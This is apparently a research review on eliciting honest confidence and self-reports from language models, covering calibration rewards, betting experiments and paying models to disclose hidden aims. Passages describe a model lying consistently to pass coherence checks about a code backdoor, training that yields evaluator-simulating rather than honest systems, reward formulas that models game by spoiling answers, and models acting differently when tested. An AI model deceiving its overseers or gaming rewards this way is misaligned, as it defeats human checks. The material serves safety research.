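Coherence checks based on the sure-loss argument don't need an outcome either. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* applies ten such checks and measures each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee against an automated market with a $1 subsidy. A forecaster that gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite loses about one cent. A second measure is the number of standard deviations between the forecasts and those that a single consistent model of the world would produce.

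The researchers then compared the violations with Brier scores on questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. Averaged over all the checks, the correlation was 0.85 for the second measure on questions from forecasting sites, and 0.49 for the guaranteed profit on questions generated from news articles. Some individual checks, including one on conditional probabilities, had correlations above 0.9, while others showed little correlation. These figures come from about a dozen forecasters, several of them the same model with different prompts, and the researchers excluded any that did worse than always answering 50%.

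Consistency seems to be more a result of good forecasting than a cause of it. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies, the forecasts improved on the checks used for the adjustment but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. For now, forecasts on those questions can only be tested for consistency.

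Consistency also depends on how the questioner obtains the probability. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used 480 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair asking whether a label was correct and the other whether it was incorrect. For the language model Qwen3.8-27B, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.29 on average when the researchers read them from the model's first word, and by 0.12 when the model stated them. With the first method, the model rejected both a statement and its opposite in 196 pairs. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the average difference was 0.06.

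A model can pass all these checks while lying if its false answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a model believes there is a 90% chance that its code contains a backdoor, and a 50% chance that an inspector would find one if it were there. It can coherently report 1% for a backdoor, 99% for none, 50% for discovery given a backdoor, and 0.5% for a backdoor that the inspector finds. The checks are most likely to catch a model that lies about one question without adjusting its answers to the others, a mistake that a more capable model would make less often.

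### Evidence markets

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling a market using what its traders submit. The main example is a market on whether one language model is better than another at some task. Traders buy and sell on the answer, and can also submit test questions with correct answers. Once the market has collected a fixed number of questions, it computes the share each model gets right and draws the winner at random, with better chances for the model with the higher share.

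Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 questions right and model B gets 60. The rule gives A odds of e^(0.2/τ) to 1 of winning, where the organiser chooses τ. If τ is 0.1, A has an 88% chance of winning. Replacing a question that both get right with one that only A gets right raises this to 89%. Because one question has so little influence, a trader gains little by withholding evidence that would hurt their position. Hossain and colleagues prove that submitting all one's evidence and reporting one's true belief is always within a small margin of the best strategy. Raising τ further weakens the incentive to withhold evidence, but it also makes the settlement more random. If τ is 1, the same question changes A's chance of winning by only a quarter of a percentage point, but that chance is just 55%.

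A trader reports a belief about how the market will settle, which may differ from the truth. If the submitted questions are unrepresentative, an honest trader should predict the unrepresentative result. The theorem also assumes that traders can leave evidence out but not fabricate it. Hossain and colleagues use a language model to check submissions for fabrication, and traders can stake money on a dispute. They reject peer prediction for this because a reviewer who also trades has a reason to approve convenient evidence.

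The same design could cover the claim that a model has a hidden aim, with logs and test results as evidence. It would still need a rule for deciding which evidence supports the claim. Agreeing on such a rule is most of the problem for a hidden aim, whereas for a test question the rule is whether the model answers correctly.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how developers could train an AI system to report what it knows, including things the developers can't observe. They called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that one broad approach cannot guarantee success.

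One approach models the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, some of which are latent, meaning that the developers don't observe them directly. An evaluator, either a person or a program, rewards the system for each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. An answer is honest if it is the one the system considers most likely. Suppose the system's job is to say whether code is correct. On simple code, the evaluator is always right, so honest answers get the full reward. But so do the answers of an evaluation simulator, a system that predicts what the evaluator would say. Honest and simulated answers differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the evaluator to notice, and the training data didn't include such code.

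The main theorem generalizes this example. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training method doesn't distinguish between systems that perform optimally in training. Training may then produce the evaluation simulator. More correct feedback of the same kind doesn't help, because the simulator and the honest system already give the same answers on everything the evaluator can judge. A second theorem covers evaluators who do make mistakes in training. If a system can learn to predict those mistakes, every system that performs optimally is dishonest, because repeating the mistakes scores higher than correcting them. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect.

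The main theorem shows that even perfect feedback on a system's answers cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not estimate how often training would go wrong. Training might still favour honesty, for example because honesty is simpler than modelling the evaluator. The theorem also does not rule out methods that look inside the system, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to provide feedback. They assume that the system and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which may make the problem easier than it really is. The proof is short and close to the familiar point that finite data fit more than one rule, but the result is useful because developers might otherwise expect perfect feedback to be enough. The same worry applies to rewards from peer prediction, since a model could learn to give the answers that score well among its training peers and keep doing so where those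 answers are false.

Eliciting a probability differs from training an AI system to be honest. The designer of a scoring rule takes the reporter's goals as given and sets a payment that makes honesty serve those goals each time the elicitor asks. Someone training an AI system shapes its goals and wants it to stay honest after training, when its answers are no longer rewarded. A scoring rule also elicits a full set of probabilities, whereas Friedl and colleagues ask for a single best guess. By their definition, a system that sees a 49% chance of a flaw in some code is honest if it answers that the code is correct, though anyone deciding whether to run the code would want to know about that 49% chance.

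## Training language models to state their confidence

Many of the questions that developers use to train language models have known answers, so a program can mark the replies. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers each question several times. The program gives 1 point to a correct answer and 0 to any other reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more common.

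This reward trains models to guess, because an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The reward also does not depend on the model's stated confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weights model Qwen3-8B this way on maths problems. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%, although it still got most problems wrong in the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics contest.

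A penalty for wrong answers removes the reason to guess. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz from work by Adam Kalai and colleagues. The quiz gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%. But the model's choice to answer or abstain shows only whether its confidence is above or below the threshold.

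### Correctness minus the Brier score

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train a model to state its confidence, using a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

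If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the best confidence to state is p, because the last term is then zero. The expected reward is then p², which is higher for likelier answers. An answer that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.36 on average, and one that is 30% likely earns 0.09. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. The proof fails if some other part of the reward depends on the stated confidence, as it does for an agent that needs to report 90% to get approval.

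The formula is the same as for the developer that loses its whole stake after an incident, with a wrong answer in place of the incident. The point for correctness serves the same purpose as that fine. Without it, a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

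RLCR can also be seen as a weighted bundle of Kalai's quizzes. Stating a confidence of q is like entering every quiz whose threshold t is below q, each weighted by 2(1 − t). Tan and colleagues prove that any reward that makes honest confidence optimal and never favours a worse answer is a weighted bundle of these quizzes plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

### Why a logarithmic penalty can reward wrong answers

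Suppose the reward is one point for a correct answer plus the logarithmic score of the stated confidence. For any given answer, honest confidence is still optimal, and the average reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is right. At p = 0.5 this is −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving one whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

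The Brier penalty avoids this because, as p rises from zero, the expected penalty never grows faster than the expected bonus for correctness. The expected logarithmic penalty grows arbitrarily fast near zero, so no fixed bonus is large enough for every p. Doubling the Brier penalty also breaks the incentive, because the expected reward for reporting p honestly becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and 50%.

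Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic version on a toy task in which the model predicted the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. The model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. With the Brier version, it was right 34% of the time and well calibrated. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model trained with the logarithmic version did not fail this way and lost only a few points of accuracy.

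Tan and colleagues did find the problem on realistic questions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, which makes some questions much harder.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
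| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The two faulty rewards did proportionally more damage on harder questions, where spoiling the answer more often raises the expected reward. Some replies late in training were just "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. Both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems. But the logarithmic reward cut accuracy only from 32% to 27% on the hard questions in another maths set, so training doesn't always teach the model to spoil answers. Shrinking the logarithmic penalty to about a fifth of its size removed the problem in practice, because spoiling then raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%.

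Even among sound rewards, the choice of formula affects the errors that remain after imperfect training. One reward that Tan and colleagues tested gives q, the model's stated confidence, for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 70%, stating 90% lowers the average reward by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05, whereas under RLCR either lowers it by 0.04. Models trained on rewards that penalize overclaiming more heavily were generally less overconfident. But this reward also cut accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, although in theory it gives models no reason to answer wrongly.

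### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and, separately, on 15,000 maths problems. To measure expected calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The last two columns show averages over six other datasets for the HotpotQA models and five for the maths models.

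| Training | Accuracy, training domain | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared on HotpotQA) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (compared on maths) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
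| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

In the training domain, RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The reward seems to matter more than the written analysis. Prompting the ordinarily trained HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without writing the analysis. Giving half a point for "I don't know" left the error at 0.31, presumably because it teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above one half.

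A separate critic, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge the first model's answers, did nearly as well, with a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. This approach requires running two large models, but the critic is not rewarded for spoiling an answer.

The improvement varied between models. On HotpotQA, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

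### ConfTuner

RLCR rewards whichever number the model happens to write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, instead score the whole distribution from which the model draws that number. After the model has answered a question, ConfTuner reads the probability wᵢ that it would write each percentage i from 0 to 100. The loss is

Σ wᵢ (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if not. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + Σ wᵢ (i/100 − p)². This is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage nearest to p. An answer that is right two times in three should therefore come with a confidence of 67%, every time.

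Because the loss is a smooth function of the probabilities, training can adjust all of them at once, without the model having to output each number first. The loss does not reward the answer itself, so ConfTuner trains the model to judge its answers but not to improve them.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on four other datasets, covering grade-school maths, trivia, questions that need implicit reasoning steps, and common misconceptions.

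| Model | Calibration error on HotpotQA, before → after | Average on the other four, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |

The Llama result is impressive, but Qwen remained badly calibrated even on the kind of question it was trained on. The theorem identifies the best possible report but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Transfer was also uneven, and Qwen's error on the grade-school maths questions stayed at 0.13 after training.

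### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues reran RLCR on Qwen3-8B and concluded that it lowers accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, the model scored 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with a correctness reward, stating its confidence in both cases. But each year's AIME has only 30 problems, and RLCR was more accurate on three of the five maths tests, including MATH-500 (90.2% against 88.0%). The evidence from code is more consistent, with RLCR less accurate on all three tests by between 1 and 5 percentage points.

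Their explanation is about how training reaches the best policy, so it does not contradict the proof. An overconfident model has to become less confident on average. Training can achieve this by making confident attempts rarer, but those attempts are also more often right, so right answers become rarer too. Ma and colleagues therefore reward the two parts of the reply separately. The reward for the answer depends only on whether it is correct, and the reward for the stated confidence is reduced by the gap between that confidence and a target. The target combines the attempt's result with the share of attempts at the same question that were right.

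With this method, average accuracy on the five maths tests was 60.8%, compared with 56.5% for RLCR, and calibration was slightly better. However, as Tan and colleagues point out, the confidence reward isn't proper. For a single attempt, a penalty equal to the plain gap encourages the model to report only 0% or 100%. Including the other attempts in the target reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

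*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that on coding problems, models trained by either method mostly stated one of a handful of confidence values, and gave many right and wrong answers the same value. Damani and colleagues had found that stated confidence was spread over the whole range on HotpotQA, so the problem may depend on the task. Randomness in the stated number also worsens a model's expected score. If a model says 60% half the time and 80% the other half for the same answer, its expected Brier score is 0.01 worse than if it always said 70%.

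Fan and colleagues measure the model's confidence instead of having the model state it in its reply. They reserve two symbols in the model's vocabulary, read the confidence from the symbols' relative probability, and train that probability directly against the results. They report that this method had the best accuracy and calibration of those they compared.

### Questions unlike those in training

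RLCR's average calibration error of 0.21 on other datasets combines errors in opposite directions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, the model trained on HotpotQA was right 91% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.30, while the untrained model's error was close to zero. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, the trained model was right 12% of the time and had an error of 0.34. If the errors ran in one direction within each dataset, the model's average stated confidence was about 61% on the easy questions and 46% on the very hard ones, so it had learned something general about difficulty, but its confidence varied far too little.

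A model's confidence in different answers to the same question can also be inconsistent. On HotpotQA, the model's confidence in its different answers to a question added up to about 1, as coherent probabilities should. On other datasets the sum was often above 1, though ordinary training gave worse results.

Later work improves on these results without solving the problem. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on maths to state a confidence before and after reasoning. This improved calibration on graduate-level science and trivia questions, but gaps between confidence and accuracy remained. Calibration error can also fall while confidence becomes worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fine-tunes a model on calibrated confidence before reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar questions, the fine-tuning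 alone cut calibration error from 0.47 to 0.25, but the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 66% to 61%. Adding reinforcement learning gave the best results overall.

Further training can undo a model's calibration. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), a model trained first on tool use and then on chemistry recovered its accuracy in chemistry, but its calibration error there was 0.51. A method designed to preserve calibration reduced the error to 0.13 at the same accuracy. A developer that updates its model therefore has to measure calibration again, even if the model's accuracy has not dropped.

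Confidence measures read from a model's internal activations don't necessarily transfer better. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable improvement when such a measure was trained on one domain, such as factual recall, and tested on another, such as mathematics. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reported more success with reusing a separately trained confidence estimator as the model it assessed was trained further, though the benefit was less consistent for models in the later stages of RLCR.

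### What the training selects

These experiments support the claim that training with a proper score makes a model more likely to give reports that score well on the training questions. The faulty rewards are some of the best evidence, because changing the formula changed the models' behaviour roughly as the theory predicts, even when the result was useless. It doesn't follow that a trained model wants a high score, or that it will report honestly elsewhere. The reward is a number that determines how the training procedure adjusts the model, and the procedure would work the same way on a system with no preferences.

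The reward selects for accurate reports, whether or not they are honest. In the proof of RLCR, p is the actual chance that the answer is right, which may differ from the model's belief. Suppose a model has an internal estimate of 90% for some kind of question but is right only 60% of the time. Training rewards it for stating 60%, whether or not the internal estimate changes. The resulting report is accurate, which may be all the developer needs, but it could be insincere.

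A model could earn the same reward in training by reporting its own estimate of being right, by learning which features of HotpotQA questions tend to go with wrong answers, or by being honest only when a question looks like a test. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about latent knowledge describes the same difficulty for answers without a stated confidence. The errors on CommonsenseQA and SimpleQA suggest that RLCR models rely partly on features specific to their training questions. These errors aren't evidence of deception, since a model that was not trying to deceive would make them too.

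More varied training questions would rule out some of these alternatives. But the training can't include a question such as "would you sabotage this task if nobody were watching?" unless someone can mark the answer. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on transfer from questions about trivia and maths, where the model had no evident reason to lie. Comparing the model's stated confidence with the bets it accepts would be a further check.

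### Wrong labels and long answers

RLCR trains a model to predict whether the marking program will accept its answer. For example, one HotpotQA question asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French". A model trained with RLCR answered "French" with 40% confidence. That answer counts as wrong because the program requires an exact match.

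Suppose a marking program rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. For an answer with a 90% chance of being right, the best confidence to state is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 81.5%. Someone who knows the error rates can correct for this. Systematic mistakes are more serious, because a program that accepts a common misconception rewards models for stating it with high confidence. Damani and colleagues found that marking errors could make training on maths unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. For several of their test datasets, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model marked the answers, so its mistakes affect the measured calibration errors.

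Long answers raise a different problem, because a single confidence can't describe many claims. If a report contains 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 36%. Stating 36% would be honest but wouldn't help a reader find any mistakes. Tan and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues that attaches a confidence to every sentence and gives each confidence a logarithmic score, based on whether a judge considers the sentence factually correct.

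Scoring sentences this way could make answers less useful. An obvious truth stated with certainty earns 0, the highest possible logarithmic score, while a claim with a 70% chance of being right earns −0.61 on average, even if the model states 70%. Without a separate reward for useful content, the model does best by leaving out everything uncertain. Scoring each sentence separately also ignores the connections between claims. If ten sentences in a report all depend on one doubtful source, they may all be wrong together, and a reader can't tell that from ten confidences of 90%.

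## Whether an AI system's bets reveal what it believes

A person who loses a $50 bet is $50 poorer, but a language model has no money and often no memory of a conversation once it ends, so it is unclear what it could lose. Researchers have used or proposed several substitutes for money, which affect a model's answers through different mechanisms.

The simplest approach is to mention a score in the prompt, for example by telling the model that someone will measure its squared error. Like a request to be careful, this only adds text for the model to respond to, and the model loses nothing by ignoring it. It might still affect the model's answer, perhaps because similar sentences came before rewards during training.

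Play money is also only text, and it is worth nothing once the session ends. However, the researcher can put the model's balance back into the prompt after each round, so early losses can influence later bets. The model can also express confidence through the size of its stake.

A reward during training changes the model itself, making high-scoring replies more common. As with calibration rewards, this doesn't require the model to be aware of the reward or motivated by it. Training rewards are the most dependable of the substitutes, but they work only on answers that someone can grade.

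Promising the model a payment, such as computing time or a donation to a cause it chooses, comes closest to an ordinary bet. The promise can change an answer only if the model cares about something beyond the conversation and expects the promise to be kept. It is unclear whether any current model meets both conditions.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

Researchers can test a model's stated probability without paying anyone by checking whether it fits what the model does. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave the same model the same description and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers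 repeated each case five times. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout.

Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 40% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 30 of them. If the 40% reflects all the information the model has, the disease should be as common among those 30 as among the other 70. If it is more common among the 30, the diagnoses contain information that the stated probability left out. The test requires no assumption about how the model weighs a missed disease against a false alarm. This is useful because nobody knows what a model's preferences are, if it has any.

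All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though often not by much. When the researchers used the stated probability to predict who was ill, adding the model's decision reduced the squared error by an average of 5 to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and both versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout. In several combinations it didn't reduce the error at all.

A model can fail this test without hiding anything. A model that rounds both 36% and 44% to 40% would fail if its decisions depended on the exact figures. A model could also fail because the two conversations give separate, noisy readings of the same case, which together predict better than either one alone.

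A second test checks whether decisions move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six more were consistent with no reversal, and in one, Llama-4 Scout on fever, the decisions sometimes moved the wrong way. Yamin and colleagues prove that the two tests together capture everything an outsider can check from a model's reports and decisions without assuming anything about its preferences. Passing both would not prove that the reports are sincere, because a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could make its decisions match its false reports.

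The researchers also told the models that the evaluation would use mean squared error, a scoring rule under which an honest report is best. Reports from DeepSeek R1 and both versions of GPT-5 changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama-4 Scout's reports changed substantially more.

The effect on the stronger models may have been small because they were already reporting their best estimates, or because the named score gave them no incentive. A better test would name a faulty rule, such as the one that gives a report of r a score of r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not. A model trying to maximize that score would move its reports to 0% or 100%.

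### Betting against a stated belief

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared models' stated probabilities with their bets. They obtained probabilities from seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed each model the site's probability as a market price and asked it to bet a limited sum so as to maximize either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money.

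A bettor who wants to maximize the expected logarithm of their money, believes the probability is p, and can buy tickets at a price q below p should spend (p − q)/(1 − q) of their money on them. At a belief of 70% and a price of 40 cents, that is half. Most of the models' bets were so far from the best bet implied by their own stated probabilities that, on average, not betting would have been closer.

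No model bet on the side implied by its stated probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. Most of the seven models had bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so an inability to follow the instructions doesn't fully explain these errors.

Seeing the market price may have changed the models' estimates. If a model gives an event a 70% chance, sees a price of 40% and settles on 55%, its best bet falls from half its money to a quarter. But it should still buy, because any compromise between 70% and 40% is above 40%. Learning from the price can therefore explain smaller bets, but not bets on the opposite side. I think it's more likely that the models confused a likely event with an underpriced one.

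A model that assigns an event an 80% probability should bet against it when a contract that pays $1 if the event happens is priced at 90 cents, but the model might buy the contract simply because the event is likely.

The models bet consistently. The directions they chose under the two objectives had a correlation of about 85 to 90%. If a model's stated probability and its bet disagree, and each is fairly stable, it isn't obvious which one is the model's belief. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Yamin and colleagues found smaller gaps in GPT-5, which suggests that the mismatch may shrink as models improve, although the tasks were different.

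### A market with play money

A stake can also provide information the elicitor did not ask for directly. In the pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), six models answered 100 maths and logic questions. Three other models, from Grok, Mistral and Qwen, then predicted whether each answer would be right. In one condition they said only yes or no. In the other they started with a million units of an invented currency and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. Each condition had nine runs and 5,400 predictions.

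The models that bet predicted correctly 81.5% of the time, and the others 79.1%. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.089). The betting models improved more over the four rounds, from 75% to 87%, while the others went from 79% to 82%, but this was partly because the betting models started lower. Neither group did very well overall. Four of the answering models were right at least 90% of the time and the other two less than 40%, so always predicting success for the four and failure for the two would have been correct 86% of the time.

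The stakes themselves were more informative.

| Stake | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Predictions with larger stakes were clearly more accurate, but the table probably exaggerates how well a stake measures confidence. The average balance grew from 1 million to 4.3 million by the start of the last round, so the models could afford larger bets just as their predictions were improving. The comparison group also never gave probabilities. The pilot therefore shows that an elicitor learns more from a stake than from a bare yes or no, but not that a stake is better than asking for a percentage.

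Even-odds bets are also a poor way to elicit exact probabilities. A model that only maximized its expected balance would stake as much as it could on its surest predictions and the minimum on the rest. Its stakes would rank its predictions roughly but would not distinguish a belief of 80% from one of 95%.

### Beliefs and staking skill

A model's betting results depend on how well it sizes its stakes, as well as on what it believes. *KellyBench* is named after John Kelly, who showed in 1956 that maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth maximizes its long-run growth. Suppose a bettor correctly believes an event has a 60% chance and can bet on it repeatedly at even odds. The formula above gives a stake of 20% of their money each time, and their money then grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. If they stake 50% each time, their money shrinks by about 3% per bet, even though their belief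 is correct and every bet has a positive expected value.

In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had five models bet on matches throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Each model received decades of match data, wrote its own forecasting programs and saw the bookmakers' odds before each day's matches. It had to place at least one bet on every match day, but the bet could be a penny. The researchers ran each model five times and scaled the starting balance to £100,000.

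| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Every model lost money on average, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit. Grady and colleagues mainly blame the forecasts, which were less accurate than the probabilities implied by the bookmakers' odds. The bookmakers' margin of about 5% also meant a model had to forecast better than the market to break even. Because the test covered only one season of matches, the ranking of the models is less certain than the general result.

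Poor bet sizing made the losses worse. In seven runs, the model wrote code for Kelly's formula but never used it when placing bets. One Kimi run ended with an accidental bet of about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on Burnley against Luton. An observer who judged the model's confidence by that stake would think it was almost certain of the result.

Some bets went against what the model had written in its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned that an apparent bargain on a Burnley match was implausible given the squad, but followed its statistical program anyway. GPT-5.4 recalled from its training data that Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0, but disregarded this because the rules allowed only bets based on a systematic strategy. Such bets reveal a program's output or the model's willingness to follow instructions.

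A bettor's stake is hard to interpret without knowing their staking rule. Many professionals stake only a fraction of the amount the Kelly criterion recommends, because their estimates may be wrong. At even odds, someone who believes 60% and stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount risks 5% of their money. An observer who assumed the full Kelly stake would infer a belief of 52.5%. If the elicitor can reward the reporter, a scoring rule avoids this problem because the reporter states a probability instead of choosing a stake.

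### Which self-reports a bet can settle

A self-report is an AI system's statement about itself. A bet can test a self-report only if someone can later find out whether it was true. The easiest case is the system's confidence in an answer, because the person who asked can check the answer and score the confidence.

A model's future behaviour is also observable, but the model partly controls it. A coding agent that forecasts whether it will ask for permission before deleting a file can change the outcome, like the developer that could cause or prevent an incident. The agent earns the most by making its behaviour predictable, whether or not the behaviour is good.

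An elicitor can reduce this problem by testing fresh copies of the model that have not seen the forecast. Those copies can't deliberately match a forecast they don't know, although they may guess it. The elicitor also learns only about behaviour in situations it can observe. A forecast of what the model would do when nobody is watching is much harder to settle, because the model may behave differently if it detects the test.

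Hidden aims are even harder to bet on. Researchers who train a model to have a particular aim know the aim is there, so they can check whether the model admits to it. For an aim that arose by accident, they could bet on whether investigators will find evidence of it by some date. But the price would depend on the investigators' skill as well as on the aim, and a model that could mislead the investigators would have a reason to report a low probability.

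Inner experience has no agreed outcome that could settle a bet. If an elicitor pays a model for saying that it suffers, or that it doesn't, the payment rewards whichever answer the elicitor prefers. A promise not to use the answer against the model might remove one reason to lie, but it wouldn't let anyone check the answer.

### Paying a model to disclose its aims

*Being honest with AIs*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers real payments to models that may have aims their developers did not intend. A developer could offer such a model computing time, or money for causes it favours, in return for evidence about its aims. It could also pay the model to do its best on tests of dangerous capabilities, to help with safety research, or to monitor other models. The developer would have to supervise how the model used the payment.

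The argument for paying a model to confess a hidden aim is that both sides could gain. A model with little chance of achieving its aim may prefer a modest but reliable payment. The developer would learn about a problem that it might otherwise discover too late. Even a confession without evidence would be informative, because a model that was honest, had good aims and understood them would not confess to bad ones.

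The main difficulty is getting the model to believe the offer. Developers control what a model sees and remembers, and they routinely test models in invented situations, so a model has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. Suppose a model gives itself a 5% chance of achieving its aim if it stays silent, and no chance if it confesses. It should confess in return for a guaranteed payment if that payment is worth more to it than 5% of the value of success. If it thinks the offer has only a one in five chance of being genuine, the promised payment has to be worth more than 25% of that value.

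Redwood Research suggests three policies to make offers more credible. First, developers would never deceive models about deals, and would avoid experiments that closely resemble fake deals. Second, they would choose a phrase, called an honesty string, and never lie to a model in a conversation that contains it. They would remove the phrase from ordinary users' messages so that users could not use it to make a lie convincing. Third, if a model loses something by helping people, especially because someone deceived it, developers would later try to compensate it.

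Compensation is meant to give a model a reason to act as if an offer were genuine even when it might be a test. The company would keep copies of the models, and preferably the conversations, so that investigators could later work out what the company owed them. But a model that doubts the original offer also has reason to doubt the promise of compensation. Redwood Research hopes that public commitments would help, because discussion of them would enter later models' training data, and a large and varied public record would be hard to fake.

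Researchers have a mixed record of keeping deals with AI models. In an experiment on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave badly when they see a particular trigger, researchers put a model in a situation much like a deal and did not follow through when it confessed. In a later experiment, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal to reveal its disagreement with its training, and the main promises were kept. But the prompt contained false statements about Anthropic's training plans, and staff explained these only after Claude asked to speak to the person responsible for model welfare.

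Even a credible offer may be too small. Redwood Research acknowledges that if a model had an 80% chance of taking over the world, no company could offer it anything as valuable. Deals are more plausible with a model that has a small chance of succeeding. They are less useful with a model that cares only about the next year, since it would gain nothing from later compensation.

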